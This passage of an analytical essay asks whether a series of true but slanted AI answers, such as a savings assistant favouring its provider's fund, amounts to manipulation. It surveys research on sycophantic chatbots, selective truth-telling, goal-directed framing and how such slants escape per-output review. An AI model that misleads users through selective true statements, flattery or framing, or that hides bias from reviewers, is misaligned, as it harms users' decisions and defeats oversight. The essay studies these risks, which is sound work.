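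If "manipulation" simply meant wrongful influence, any answer that the principle made wrong for belonging to the set would also be manipulative, since each answer influences the customer. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few philosophers define manipulation this way. Allen Wood, for example, thinks that moral arguments should appeal to objective facts that give us a reason to condemn something, and that words like "manipulation" are more useful if they refer to such facts. If a reviewer had to decide that the savings assistant was acting wrongly before she could call it manipulative, she would learn nothing new by using the word.

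### The bias view

There are three main responses to the argument. On the bias view, the first premise is false because nobody manipulated the customer. The assistant gave her biased advice, which may have cost her $600.

This view fits the account of manipulation that Gorin describes as dominant among philosophers, though he rejects it. On that account, manipulation occurs only if someone intentionally bypasses or subverts another person's rational capacities. Nobody intended that in the trained and chance variants. Even in the designed variant, the customer thought about true and relevant points and drew her own conclusions. The bias view is also simple. A bathroom scale that reads two pounds too heavy misleads its owner every morning, and we can explain everything wrong with it without mentioning manipulation.

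But the designed variant is more like a scale that its maker sets to read two pounds too high in order to sell diet pills. The owner has a complaint about how the maker treated him, even if losing weight does him good. The bias alone cannot explain this complaint, because an ordinary faulty scale has the same bias, and harm cannot explain it if he is better off.

A defender of the bias view could say that the maker deceived him, which is a separate wrong. That works for the scale because every reading is false. But the savings assistant's answers are all true, so we would have to explain how a series can deceive someone when none of its members does. The bias view is therefore convincing for the chance variant and defensible for the trained variant, but for the designed variant it mostly replaces the question of how such a series can manipulate with the question of how it can deceive.

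### The plan view

On the plan view, the third premise is false. Each answer is manipulative because of the plan or policy behind it, just as the swindler's birthday card is. Gorin's story of the man who spends two months giving honest advice to prepare for a lie supports this view. So does Radim Belohrad's claim, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that manipulators always misrepresent their intentions. In the designed variant, the company misrepresents its intentions from the first answer.

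It is harder to say which answers are manipulative. Suppose the company builds the lean in two steps. The assistant first picks a point even-handedly. If that point favours an alternative, the assistant swaps it for one that favours the fund 20% of the time. The customer still hears a favourable point 60% of the time, because half of the original picks favour the fund and a fifth of the other half get swapped. The software could record each swap, and it would be natural to call the ten or so swapped answers the manipulative ones.

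Suppose instead that the assistant makes a single weighted choice, with a 60% chance of favouring the fund. This design has no swaps to record, and no favourable answer is more suspect than another. The customer could not tell the two designs apart and would have the same complaint about both. It would be strange if she were manipulated ten times a year under one design and sixty under the other.

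A defender of the plan view can avoid this result by saying that all hundred answers are manipulative in both designs, since one plan produced them all. But forty of those answers favour alternatives. Calling those forty manipulative makes sense if the company included them to make the assistant look balanced. It makes less sense if the company merely chose not to slant more of the answers.

The plan view also has difficulty with the trained variant, where there is no plan. Its defenders could substitute the assistant's policy for the plan, since the policy does explain the slant, but a policy is not an aim. The ordinary faulty scale also has a stable disposition to read too heavy, and we do not call each of its readings manipulative.

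### The pattern view

On the pattern view, all three premises are true and the series itself is manipulative. A man walking behind a woman at one street corner is not yet following her, because following someone takes many corners. Similarly, one savings answer has no lean, does not show whether the assistant responds to changes in the funds' merits, and does not give a false impression of the balance of reasons. If features like these make an influence manipulative, and only the series has them, then only the series is manipulative.

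People already judge each other partly by patterns. The philosopher Kate Abramson points out that we respond differently to someone who once lied and to someone who is fundamentally dishonest. Anger is usually about an act, but we can also feel contempt for a steady disposition. The comparison is limited because a dishonest person has normally told some lies we could point to, whereas on the pattern view a series can be manipulative even if no answer in it is.

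Defenders of the pattern view cannot rely on the words of the answers alone, because the chance variant can contain the same words. They must also consider what produced the series, such as the company's purpose or the assistant's policy. Nor can they give a precise number of answers at which a series becomes manipulative. This vagueness seems tolerable, since there is also no precise number of corners at which walking behind someone becomes following her.

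A slant spread over a population is a harder case for the pattern view. If 100 customers ask one question each, the series exists only in the company's records, and no customer receives it. Defenders of the pattern view would have to say either that the company manipulated nobody or that it manipulated its customers as a group. This case is easier for the plan view, which allows each customer to be the victim of one manipulative answer. We could also look at the company's choice of slant, a single decision about how to treat all of them.

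The pattern view seems to fit best when one customer asks a hundred questions in the designed variant. It implies the same verdict on the swapping assistant and the weighted one, and it explains why her complaint is about the year's advice. It fits less well when each customer asks only once.

### Nagging

Nagging is a common example of manipulation, though a single request is usually innocent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the example as a "program" of continual nagging. Suppose a teenager asks her father for a new phone at breakfast, and he says no. She asks again at dinner, and then twice a day for three weeks. Her first request was innocent, but by the fortieth she is nagging, even if she uses the same words.

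Michael Cholbi observes that resisting temptation wears people down, so they may form intentions that do not reflect their considered values. Noggle argues in *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* that pressure works only if the target acts against his better judgment. On either explanation, the father may give in at the fortieth request because of the thirty-nine before it.

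This seems to support the pattern view, especially since the teenager hides nothing and may have no plan. But someone who knows what came before can object to the fortieth request itself, because it ignores many refusals. The first request is innocent, but the later ones look innocent only to someone who has not heard the others. A reviewer who could read the conversation history might therefore have stopped the nagging after three or four requests.

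The history would help her less with the savings assistant. The customer asks a new question each time and has never refused anything, so the sixtieth favourable answer doesn't disregard anything she has said. Nagging is therefore good evidence that manipulation can consist of acts that each look innocent, but weaker evidence that each of those acts can actually be innocent.

### Gaslighting

The word "gaslighting" comes from a play and a 1944 film, and the film fits the plan view well. Gregory secretly searches the attic for jewels that belong to his wife, Paula. When he lights the gas lamps there, the lamps in the rest of the house dim, and he tells her she is imagining it. He also moves things around the house and persuades her that she moved them and forgot, until she no longer trusts her own mind. A guest who heard him say that she seemed overtired might think him a considerate husband.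 But his acts only look innocent, and the guest would see through some of them after learning one fact, such as that Gregory moved the things himself.

In *On Gaslighting*, Abramson (2024) examines gaslighting as a distinctive moral phenomenon. She thinks it typically takes place over long periods and involves patterns of bad conduct, so the motives behind it must be part of the gaslighter's character and not a sudden impulse. *Epistemic dimensions of gaslighting* (Spear, 2019) describes Abramson's 2014 account, in which the gaslighter aims to destroy his target's standing to disagree with him. He demands that she see things his way and backs up the demand with open or implied threats, for example to leave her.

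One remark could hardly achieve that aim. In the 1952 film *Pat and Mike*, which Abramson also discusses, Collier wants his fiancée, Pat, to give up her golf career. After she narrowly loses a tournament, he tells her that she has done enough and worked long enough. A loving partner might say the same thing, but it becomes sinister in combination with his other remarks, which treat her as someone who cannot manage her own life.

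Spear disagrees with Abramson about the gaslighter's methods. He thinks a gaslighter can succeed without threats, by relying on his victim's trust and giving her selective evidence that she is incompetent. Once she doubts herself, the gaslighter can use that doubt to win particular arguments. For example, a husband might point out every real lapse in his wife's memory and never mention the many times she was right. Like the savings assistant, he says only true things. People who know his aim will still be inclined to condemn each reminder, which supports the plan view, but his wife loses confidence because he mentions only her lapses.

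Another of Abramson's cases, discussed in *Gaslighting and Peer Disagreement*, shows how examining incidents one at a time can mislead. A woman changed her field of philosophy in graduate school because of what she called an "overwhelming accumulation of small incidents". When she told fellow students that she felt ostracized because of her gender, they asked for examples and explained away each one. But even if each incident has a plausible innocent explanation, it may not be plausible that they were all innocent. If there were twenty incidents, each with an independent 90% chance of being innocent, the chance that all were innocent would be only about 12%. Incidents in one department are unlikely to be independent, so the real figure could be different, but the students could not have found it by discussing each example separately.

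Philosophers disagree about whether the fellow students had to intend anything to gaslight her. Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argues that they did not, because people recognize the case as gaslighting without knowing what the students wanted. In a later article, Kirk-Giannini adds that accounts that don't require intention may be easier to apply, but that some risk counting too many things as gaslighting, since ordinary speakers contradict each other's beliefs all the time. If gaslighting is a form of manipulation and needs no intention, then the savings assistant in the trained variant could be manipulative even though it has no plan.

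Manne (2023), in *Moral Gaslighting*, argues that gaslighting can be purely structural, which Abramson denies. Manne also argues that gaslighters can make people feel morally defective instead of mad. In a real case, a con artist's wife found his prison records, and he won her back partly by praising her as a forgiving person. Asking someone to be forgiving is often decent, so this kind of gaslighting can be especially hard to recognize from a single appeal.

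### Microaggressions

The psychiatrist Chester Pierce introduced the term "microaggression" in 1970 for subtle slights that Black Americans constantly receive from white people. He granted that any one of them might be "relatively innocuous" but thought their cumulative effect was enormous. Rini (2020), in *Taking the Measure of Microaggression*, argues that "micro" should mean that the act is part of a larger whole, not that it is small. Rini compares this to microeconomics, which studies the parts of an economy even though some of them are huge companies.

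One of Rini's examples closely resembles the savings assistant. An elderly professor always addresses his male colleagues as "Professor" but sometimes calls a female colleague "Ms." He apologizes whenever someone corrects him, but eventually does it again. Because anyone can get a title wrong once, his colleagues can recognize the problem only by comparing how he addresses men and women over time, and even then they may disagree about whether he is doing it on purpose.

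Scholars disagree about whether single microaggressions are innocent. Kahn thinks that some are harmless or nearly harmless in isolation and become a serious problem only through repetition, while others are rude or insulting even if they happen once. *Microaggressions as Negligence* treats most of them as negligent, meaning that they only look innocent and the people who commit them are at fault for not taking enough care. The exceptions include "environmental" microaggressions, which no particular person commits.

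On Rini's own account, an event counts as a microaggression if the person it happens to belongs to an oppressed group and suspects, without being sure, that oppression was behind it. A similar definition of manipulation, based on the target's suspicion, would exclude the savings customer, who suspects nothing. Brunning (2024), in *Microaggression and ambiguous experience*, doubts that ambiguity is essential even to microaggressions, because people can be certain that someone's behaviour towards them is oppressive, and other people can create or remove their doubts. Brunning thinks this supports an account based on social structure instead.

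Rini's objection to one such account, by Emily McTernan, might also apply to the pattern view, but it is much weaker there if somebody has access to the assistant or its records. McTernan defines microaggressions partly by their role in sustaining oppression while seeming innocuous. Rini replies that society is so complicated, and the role so well hidden, that nobody could confidently say which remarks qualify, and anyone who claimed to know would sound like a conspiracy theorist. A person who calls the savings assistant manipulative while admitting that every answer is fine may sound like one too. But the company can count its assistant's answers and ask it the same question a thousand times, which nobody can do with a whole society.

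Microaggressions are a better example of cumulative wrong than of cumulative manipulation. According to the publisher's description of Rini's *The Ethics of Microaggression*, a pattern of them does harm by reminding members of marginalized groups of their precarious position. The people responsible often have no connection to each other and need not be steering anyone towards a particular choice. The savings assistant, by contrast, comes from one company and steers that company's customers towards one product.

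### Slanted teachers and newspapers

If a slanted series of true statements can be manipulative, the pattern view may be too broad. A history teacher might choose slightly more examples that flatter one political party, and a conservative newspaper might run more accurate stories about the failures of the left than of the right. Few people would say that all such teachers and newspapers manipulate their audiences.

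One response is to accept the label "manipulative" but deny that it is always a criticism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions misdirection in games and emotional appeals in drama as influences that might be manipulative without being wrong. This makes the pattern view easier to accept but less useful, since a reviewer would still need a way to distinguish the savings assistant from the newspaper.

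She might appeal to trust. Spear argues that gaslighting works only if the victim trusts the gaslighter, and the savings customer also relies on the assistant for advice. The customer's trust helps explain why a slight slant could affect her and why she would feel betrayed. But pupils often trust a teacher at least as much, and a sincere teacher who is unaware of his bias does not seem to manipulate them.

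Concealment separates these cases better. Most readers of a conservative newspaper know that it is conservative and can allow for that. Alan Strudler suggests that someone manipulates a person if he changes her behaviour through a chain of events that works only because she is unaware of it. The newspaper may still persuade people who know its politics, whereas the savings assistant might sell far less of the fund if customers knew about its lean. The sincere teacher conceals nothing, because he does not know he has anything to conceal. Likewise, the company in the trained variant conceals nothing until it discovers the slant and keeps quiet about it.

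A third reply appeals to a duty of impartiality. Judges have this duty, and financial advisers arguably owe their clients balanced advice, but barristers and obvious salespeople have no such duty. The duty would also help to justify the even-handed baseline, since mentioning the fund 60% of the time is a fault only if the customer was entitled to something closer to 50%. But a breach of the duty is not always manipulation. A referee who unconsciously favours the home team fails to be impartial but does not manipulate the visitors. Someone who holds the bias view could therefore accept the duty and say that the company did nothing worse than breach it.

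The pattern view is most plausible if it requires both concealment and purpose. A series would then be manipulative if someone slants it to win people over and those people do not know about the slant. By this test, the sincere teacher, the openly conservative newspaper and the chance variant are not manipulative, but the designed variant is. The drawback is that the trained variant is not manipulative either, unless training favoured the slant because it sold the fund and that can count as a purpose.

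### Consequences for per-output review

Per-output review still works as a check for manipulation only under the bias view. On that view, nobody manipulated the customer, so a reviewer who passed all hundred answers missed no manipulation. The company would still need a separate test for bias.

On the plan view, the reviewer was wrong about each manipulative answer, although she judged reasonably from what she could see. In the designed variant, the company could correct this by showing her its instruction to favour the fund alongside every answer. But if that instruction makes all hundred answers manipulative, she would reject them all regardless of content, so she would be judging the instruction rather than the answers. The swapping design might be an exception, since a record of the swaps would let her reject about ten answers and pass the rest. The trained variant has no instruction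 to show her.

On the pattern view, she was right about every answer and still missed the manipulation. More background about any one answer would not help her, because there is nothing wrong with it. She would also need to judge the series as a whole. The company could correct a swapped answer by sending the customer the point the assistant left out, but if the fault is only in the series, there is no single answer to correct. The company would instead have to change how often the assistant favours the fund and tell the customer that the advice she received over the past year was slanted.

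## Misleading people by selecting among true statements

All hundred of the savings assistant's answers are true, yet on the pattern view they together misrepresent the balance of reasons between the funds. Misleading someone by choosing which true statements to make is called selective truth-telling, or, among psychologists, paltering. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a taxonomy of deception by language models, distinguishes fabrication, which produces false content; omission, which leaves out relevant truths; and "pragmatic distortion", which uses technically true statements to mislead through framing, selective emphasis or implication. The savings assistant does a little of both omission and pragmatic distortion, since every answer leaves out one point and the year's answers as a whole emphasize one side.

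*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) distinguishes local truth, the truth of each separate claim, from global truth, the truth of the conclusion the claims support. In its experiment, a chatbot instructed to use only accurate claims could still increase people's belief in conspiracy theories. A reviewer who checks each answer for accuracy is checking local truth, and the conclusion may still be false.

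### Taking a selection for a fair sample

When the assistant mentions a point in favour of the provider's fund, the customer learns the point and also that the assistant mentioned it. In the example, every question has a true point on each side, so the existence of a favourable point is no evidence that the fund is better. But the customer doesn't know this. She assumes that the assistant mentions whatever an impartial adviser would happen to mention, and that an impartial adviser would have slightly more good things to say about a better fund.

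Suppose she thinks that an impartial adviser would make a favourable point 52.4% of the time if the provider's fund is the better choice, and 47.6% of the time if it is the worse one. The first figure is 1.1 times the second. By Bayes' rule, each favourable point then multiplies her odds that the fund is better by 1.1, and each unfavourable point divides them by 1.1. After *f* favourable and *u* unfavourable points,

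new odds = old odds × 1.1^(*f* − *u*).

She starts the year at 50%, which is odds of 1 to 1. One favourable answer raises the odds to 1.1 to 1, or about 52%. Sixty favourable and forty unfavourable answers multiply the odds by 1.1 a net twenty times, to about 6.7 to 1, so she ends the year about 87% sure that the provider's fund is better. With fifty of each, she would have stayed at 50%.

| Answers so far | Favourable | Unfavourable | Her belief that the fund is better |
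|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 4 | 55% |
| 50 | 30 | 20 | 72% |
| 100 | 60 | 40 | 87% |
| 200 | 120 | 80 | 98% |

In this model, the harm is the sum of small, equal contributions from each favourable answer, and the order of the answers makes no difference. Replacing one unfavourable answer with a favourable one multiplies the odds by 1.21, so ten replacements produce the full rise from 50% to 87%.

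The customer's arithmetic is correct, and her only mistake is about how the assistant picks its points. If she knew that it favours the fund 60% of the time whichever fund is better, a favourable answer would be equally likely either way, and all hundred answers should leave her estimate at 50%. The strength of true statements as evidence therefore depends on how their source selects them.

The figure of 1.1 is invented, and the result is sensitive to it. With 1.02, she would end the year at only about 60%. The calculation also treats every point as new information, although a year of answers about funds would surely repeat some points, and it ignores the fact that people forget. The same calculation applies to the chance variant.

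A selection of true results can mislead people even when they also have an unbiased source, at least in a computer model. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) simulates scientists, policy makers and a propagandist. Each round, the propagandist passes on only those of the scientists' results that favour the worse of two theories. The policy makers also hear from some scientists directly. Every result they receive is genuine, yet in many of the simulated settings they become nearly certain of the false theory while the scientists converge on the true one. This happens partly because a policy maker can receive the same result from both a scientist and the propagandist, and count it twice.

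### A chatbot that only agrees

A chatbot can mislead people with true statements even when, unlike the propagandist and the savings company, it favours no fixed conclusion. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) set out to explain cases like that of Eugene Torres, an accountant who began using a chatbot for office work and within weeks believed he was trapped in a false universe. They suspected that the cause was sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and validate whatever its user says, and they built a mathematical model of a conversation to test this.

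The user in the model is unsure about one yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion. The more strongly she believes something, the more likely she is to voice it.
2. The chatbot privately draws some relevant facts, such as the day's news about vaccines.
3. The chatbot picks one thing to report. If it is impartial in that round, it picks one of its facts at random. If it is sycophantic, it picks whatever will most increase her confidence in the opinion she has just voiced.
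4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, and the next round begins.

Suppose she says she has doubts about the flu shot, and the day's two facts are a study that found no link between vaccines and autism and a report of a child's severe allergic reaction. An impartial chatbot is equally likely to mention either. A sycophantic one mentions the allergic reaction or, if it can invent things, claims that the study found a link.

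Chandra and colleagues started every simulated user at 50% sure of the false answer and gave the chatbot two facts per round, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth. They varied the share of sycophantic rounds from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps. At each setting they ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds and counted how many users ever became at least 99% sure of the false answer, an outcome they call a catastrophic delusional spiral.

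They compared a chatbot that could invent facts with one that could only report true ones, and a naive user with an informed one. The naive user takes the chatbot to be impartial. The informed user knows exactly how a sycophantic chatbot picks its replies but not how often this one is sycophantic, which she estimates during the conversation.

| Chatbot | Naive user | Informed user |
|---|---|---|
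| Can invent facts | More spirals than with an impartial chatbot even at 10% sycophancy, and half of all users spiral at 100% | Far fewer spirals, but still more than with an impartial chatbot at 10% to 50% sycophancy; the rate declines from about 60% |
| Reports only true facts | Fewer spirals than with the inventing chatbot, but still more than with an impartial one even at 10% sycophancy | Fewer than for naive users, but still more than with an impartial chatbot from 20% sycophancy upwards |

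A chatbot that made up facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion, also misled some naive users. At every setting, though, it misled fewer of them than a sycophantic chatbot did, so made-up facts alone did not explain the spirals.

The strictly factual chatbot is the relevant case for benign outputs because it never says anything false. When the user voices the false view, a factual chatbot that always validates her can find a supporting fact unless both of the day's facts point to the truth. Under the model's settings, it succeeds 64% of the time, whereas an impartial chatbot would report a fact supporting the false view only 40% of the time. When she voices the true view, the validating chatbot finds support 84% of the time.

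New users voice each view equally often, so 60% of the facts in the first replies they receive point to the truth, the same as with an impartial chatbot. But once a naive user has heard three more facts for the false view than for the true one, she is about 77% sure of the false view. She then voices it so often that the average reply pushes her further towards it, whereas an impartial chatbot's average reply would still move her back towards the truth.

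A chatbot can lead some users to near-certainty in a falsehood without aiming to convince anyone. It validates one message at a time, and Chandra and colleagues stress that the confident belief emerges from the interaction. It confirms the truth just as readily for users who start out in that direction. This behavior is hard to classify under most accounts of manipulation because nobody intends the false belief. The condition that Pepp and her co-authors propose concerns why the replies occur. They occur because they please people, which may explain the flattery, but their tendency to produce false beliefs plays no part in explaining them.

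Warning the user helps less than one might expect. For informed users, the factual chatbot was even more dangerous than the one that invented claims, probably because selected truths are harder to detect statistically than inventions. The savings customer would benefit more from a warning. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is impartial and a 50% chance that it favours the fund 60% of the time regardless of merit. After her year of answers, she should be about 85% sure that the assistant is biased and only 56% sure that the fund is better. To reach those estimates, however, she would have to suspect the right kind of bias and keep count of a hundred answers.

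### Limits of the simulation

A simulation like this can show that a mechanism is possible, but not how many people it affects. Chandra and colleagues chose their numbers for plausibility and convenience, although they report that other values give similar patterns. The simulated user has no friends, doctors or newspapers to consult, and she discusses the same question a hundred times.

They present the ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well people could resist, and argue that if even she can spiral, nobody should be surprised when humans do. This is a persuasive reply to anyone who blames the victims for sloppy thinking. But calling her an upper limit seems too strong, because a stubborn person who ignores whatever chatbots tell him reasons badly but is in no danger from this chatbot.

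Real spirals also contain messages that a competent reviewer would hardly call benign. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), which examines conversations of people who went through such spirals, chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user in 37.5% of their messages and sometimes dismissed counter-evidence. One told a user that an idea was the kind that becomes intellectual property worth billions. A later mathematical model, *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026), adds the user's own biases and love of flattery. In this model, opinion can switch between two stable interpretations, one of them delusional. The simulation with the factual chatbot therefore isolates one factor in these cases, and a reviewer of single messages could have caught some of the others.

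### True examples of the wrong rule

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) describes the same problem as one of sampling. Someone who receives enough evidence from the world will tend towards the hypothesis that fits the world best. But if a chatbot asks what she thinks and then supplies examples typical of her hypothesis, she is updating on evidence that her hypothesis helped to produce. Taking those examples for a fair sample is enough to mislead her, even without bias or wishful thinking.

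They prove that such a chatbot teaches its users nothing on average. Suppose users think rule A has a 30% chance of being correct and rule B a 70% chance, and that 30% of them name A as their guess and 70% name B. Suppose also that a certain kind of example turns up 60% of the time under A and 40% under B, and that the chatbot draws its example from whichever rule the user named. Then 46% of users see that kind of example, and their belief in A rises to 39%. The other 54% see the opposite kind, and their belief in A falls to 22%. The average is still 30%. But an individual who keeps receiving examples drawn from one guess grows more confident in it, whether or not it is right.

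Batista and Griffiths tested this on 557 people with a version of a classic puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but many people guess something narrower, such as "increases by 2". In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Between rounds, a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 gave them new sequences.

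| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| As it normally would, with no special instruction | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

A fifth group had a chatbot with instructions to be enthusiastic and agreeable, and 11.8% of them found the rule.

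In the group whose guesses the chatbot confirmed, its instructions called for sequences that fit both the participant's guess and the true rule, which was three even numbers. If a participant guessed "increases by 2", the chatbot might offer 8-10-12. A reviewer who checked that sequence against the true rule would have to pass it. The fault was that the chatbot never offered the kind of sequence the participant needed, such as 2-8-14, which fits the true rule but not the guess.

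Most strikingly, the ordinary chatbot did about as badly as the one instructed to confirm. The difference between confirming and random sequences is also clear, but the difference between confirming and contradicting sequences (8.4% against 14.1%) could easily be chance. People in the random group also dropped out more often, with 16% giving no final confidence rating, compared with about 2% in the confirming group. Guessing a rule about numbers for five minutes is also very different from deciding where to keep one's savings, and Batista and Griffiths acknowledge that the effect on deeply held beliefs remains unknown.

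### Persuading someone who knows the rule

The naive users and the savings customer go wrong because they misunderstand how someone selected their evidence. Full disclosure would not always remove the problem. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that a persuader can benefit even when the listener is perfectly rational and knows exactly what the persuader is doing.

In their example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict. Both know there is a 30% chance the defendant is guilty, and the judge convicts if she thinks guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses the investigation, including whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order, but the law requires him to report the full result. The judge always acquits if there is no investigation, and she convicts 30% of the time if the investigation always reveals the truth.

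The prosecutor does best with an investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and also does so for three in seven innocent defendants. Out of 100 defendants:

- the 30 guilty ones all get a result that points to guilt;
- 30 of the 70 innocent ones get the same result;
- the other 40 get a result that clears them.

When a result points to guilt, the judge knows there is a 50% chance that the defendant is guilty, which is just enough for her to convict. She convicts 60% of defendants although she knows that 70% are innocent. Her verdicts are correct for 70% of defendants, the same share as if she had acquitted everyone without looking at any evidence, so the investigation has helped only the prosecutor.

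The judge's beliefs are correct on average. Sixty results raise her belief in guilt to 50% and forty lower it to zero, so the average stays at the 30% she started with. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that this holds for any rational listener who knows how the evidence arises. A persuader can spread out such a listener's beliefs so that more of them fall just past the point where she acts, but he cannot shift their average. The savings company does shift the average in the worked example, where its typical customer goes from 50% to 87%, which is possible only because she does not know the rule.

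Concealment matters here because the company could no longer make customers overrate the fund on average if it published its rule and they understood it. It might still arrange its evidence so that more of them invest than would if they knew everything. It is doubtful whether that is manipulation. It is not on accounts that require hidden influence, since customers would know the rule, just as the judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

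Another difference is that the prosecutor chooses which question to investigate but cannot hide the answer, whereas the savings assistant knows two true points and leaves one out. Economists have since studied persuaders who can choose which results to reveal. According to *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025), such a persuader can sometimes do as well as one who cannot hide results, because the listener allows for his selectivity. This requires her to treat silence as a sign that the result is unfavorable to him, so that he never gains by saying nothing.

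Selective disclosure can hurt a persuader when the listener cannot tell how much he might be hiding. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026) consider a persuader who publicly commits to one experiment but can privately run more and reveal only the results he likes. They prove that the persuader cannot get the full benefit of persuasion if he would gain by selecting from the extra experiments and the listener is uncertain enough about how many he can run. A company whose customers understood this might want an outsider to verify how its assistant chooses its points, but savings customers who suspect nothing give it no such reason.

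### The same facts in a different order

A regulator might order the savings assistant to mention both points in every answer. Each point would then appear a hundred times, but *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) suggests that the answers could still be slanted.

JANUS is a set of 160 invented scenarios, twenty in each of eight areas such as finance, healthcare and law. Each scenario has six facts, three for a decision and three against it. In one, a 60-year-old is considering a fund for her retirement. The fund returned 8.2% a year over three years, but it charges 1.45% a year and once lost 18% in a year. The researchers asked twelve model configurations, some of them the same model with and without step-by-step reasoning, to summarize the facts for the person deciding.

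Each configuration wrote two summaries per scenario from the same facts in the same shuffled order. One set of instructions called for a neutral summary, while the other assigned a role and a goal, such as a health-plan enrolment specialist trying to get more families to join. The instructions never specified how to pursue the goal or called for deception.

The goal hardly changed which facts the models included. Favourable facts appeared in 99.3% of the neutral summaries and 98.9% of the goal-directed ones, and adverse facts in 99.6% and 98.5%. The larger changes were these:

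- **Order.** The researchers paired each favourable fact with each adverse one and checked which came first. With a goal, the favourable fact came first more often, by about eleven percentage points on average. The shift was statistically significant for eleven of the twelve configurations.
- **Framing.** A grading model scored each mention of a fact as favouring the goal (1), neutral (0) or unfavourable to it (−1). The average score rose by 0.2, and all twelve configurations showed a significant rise.
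- **Emphasis.** Seven configurations changed the share of text they gave to each side by a significant amount.

Nearly all of these summaries would have passed a check that every material fact was present. A slant in the order of facts is also very hard to see in a single summary, because some fact has to come first. Suppose the savings assistant had to give both points and would otherwise have put each side first equally often. A shift of the average size would put the fund's point first in about 61% of answers, nearly as strong as its original lean.

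Framing is different because a reader can often see it. In an insurance scenario, the neutral summary listed a family's maximum yearly payment as $8,900. The goal-directed summary called it "just $8,900" and described the lack of ordinary cover outside the plan's network as an "emergency safety net". It also claimed that this restriction keeps premiums low, which was not among the facts. A competent reviewer could object to that summary without seeing any other, so it probably doesn't count as benign.

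Two human judges compared the summaries in each of the 25 pairs with the highest distortion scores and the 25 with the lowest, without knowing which summary was goal-directed. They picked the goal-directed summary as giving a more favourable impression than the facts warrant in 56% of judgments on the high-scoring pairs and 14% on the low-scoring pairs. So the scores are a rough measure of something people recognize. People may also disagree about what counts as misleading. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), both human and AI judges agreed less about which statements were misleading than about any other category they labelled.

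The distortion was strongest in media, workplace and financial scenarios and close to zero in legal ones for most models. Bigger models and models that reasoned before answering were not reliably more neutral. Adding an instruction not to soften or amplify any fact cut the framing effect by more than half in the two small models where it was tried. Eight of the twelve configurations were versions of Llama 3.1 or Qwen3, which are well behind the best current systems, so the size of the effect may not carry over to those. The main finding is still relevant to the savings assistant, because a company could get a slant by telling its model what the company wants to sell, without deciding on a rule like 60%.

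### Choosing what to offer

A company can also mislead customers without making any claims, by selecting which products they see and letting them form opinions from genuine experience. *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2024) models a platform that offers a user one of several products at a time and sets the price. Each product is either good or bad, and the user finds out slowly, because only bad products disappoint her and they can take time to do so. A bad product takes longer if it is "glossy", meaning that something about it hides its faults for a while. The paper's examples include mobile games that let new players win early on.

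The user knows that bad products may be glossy, and she updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule. Each time she uses a product without disappointment, she thinks slightly better of it, and the platform can charge slightly more. Before big data, the platform knows no more than she does, so it offers whichever product looks best to both of them. With big data, it can tell from the behaviour of similar customers which products are glossy. The user does not realize this, so she learns nothing from the platform's choice of product.

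The platform's new knowledge has two opposing effects. The platform knows that a glossy product is bad and will eventually disappoint the user, which is a reason to steer her away from it. Acemoglu and colleagues call this the helpfulness effect. But the platform also knows that the product will look good for some time, during which her opinion of it and the price will rise. That is a reason to steer her toward it, which they call the manipulation effect. If the gloss fades quickly, the helpfulness effect is stronger and the user is better off than before. She is worse off if the gloss lasts, because the manipulation effect is then stronger. The platform's profits rise in both cases.

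In the extreme case, gloss never fades. Suppose the user thinks a product has a 50% chance of being good, and that half of all bad products are glossy. As months pass without disappointment, she rules out the bad products whose faults would have appeared by now, and her confidence that the product is good rises towards 67%. The platform has known from the start that it is bad. Her experiences were real, and they would have been fair evidence if the platform had not chosen the product based on how she was likely to experience it.

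More choice can make this worse. When gloss is long-lasting, the user's initial opinions of the products are similar, and the platform already has enough products, adding another lowers her expected welfare because the platform becomes more likely to have a glossy product to sell.

The result depends heavily on the user not drawing conclusions from what the platform offers. Acemoglu and colleagues note that if she did, she could treat any departure from the product she thinks best as a sign of manipulation, and the platform could not use its secret knowledge. They consider this assumption realistic because few people understand how much platforms can predict. The model is theoretical, though, and does not estimate how long gloss lasts for any real product. For simplicity, it also assumes that the platform detects gloss perfectly.

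The savings company could do something similar if it had many funds. Its assistant might recommend whichever fund had the charges that customers take longest to notice, such as a penalty for leaving after five years. Each recommendation could be accurate and mention the penalty, and each customer could be pleased with the fund for years. A reviewer who read one recommendation would not know what the company had learned from earlier customers about when people notice the penalty. *A model of behavioral manipulation*, a Brookings Institution summary of the research, similarly doubts that regulators could design suitable rules without the platform's detailed information.

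## Whether small influences on people add up

The estimate that the savings customer ends the year 87% sure of the provider's fund assumes that she never forgets a point. Suppose she asks two questions a week for fifty weeks and forgets a tenth of what she remembers each week. The assistant gives her an average of 0.4 more points a week for the fund than for the alternatives. Once the fund is four points ahead in her memory, she forgets 0.4 points of that lead each week, so the lead stops growing. By the earlier arithmetic, a four-point lead makes her only 59% sure. If she forgets half each week, she never gets past 52% sure.

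### Accumulating, fading, saturating and cancelling

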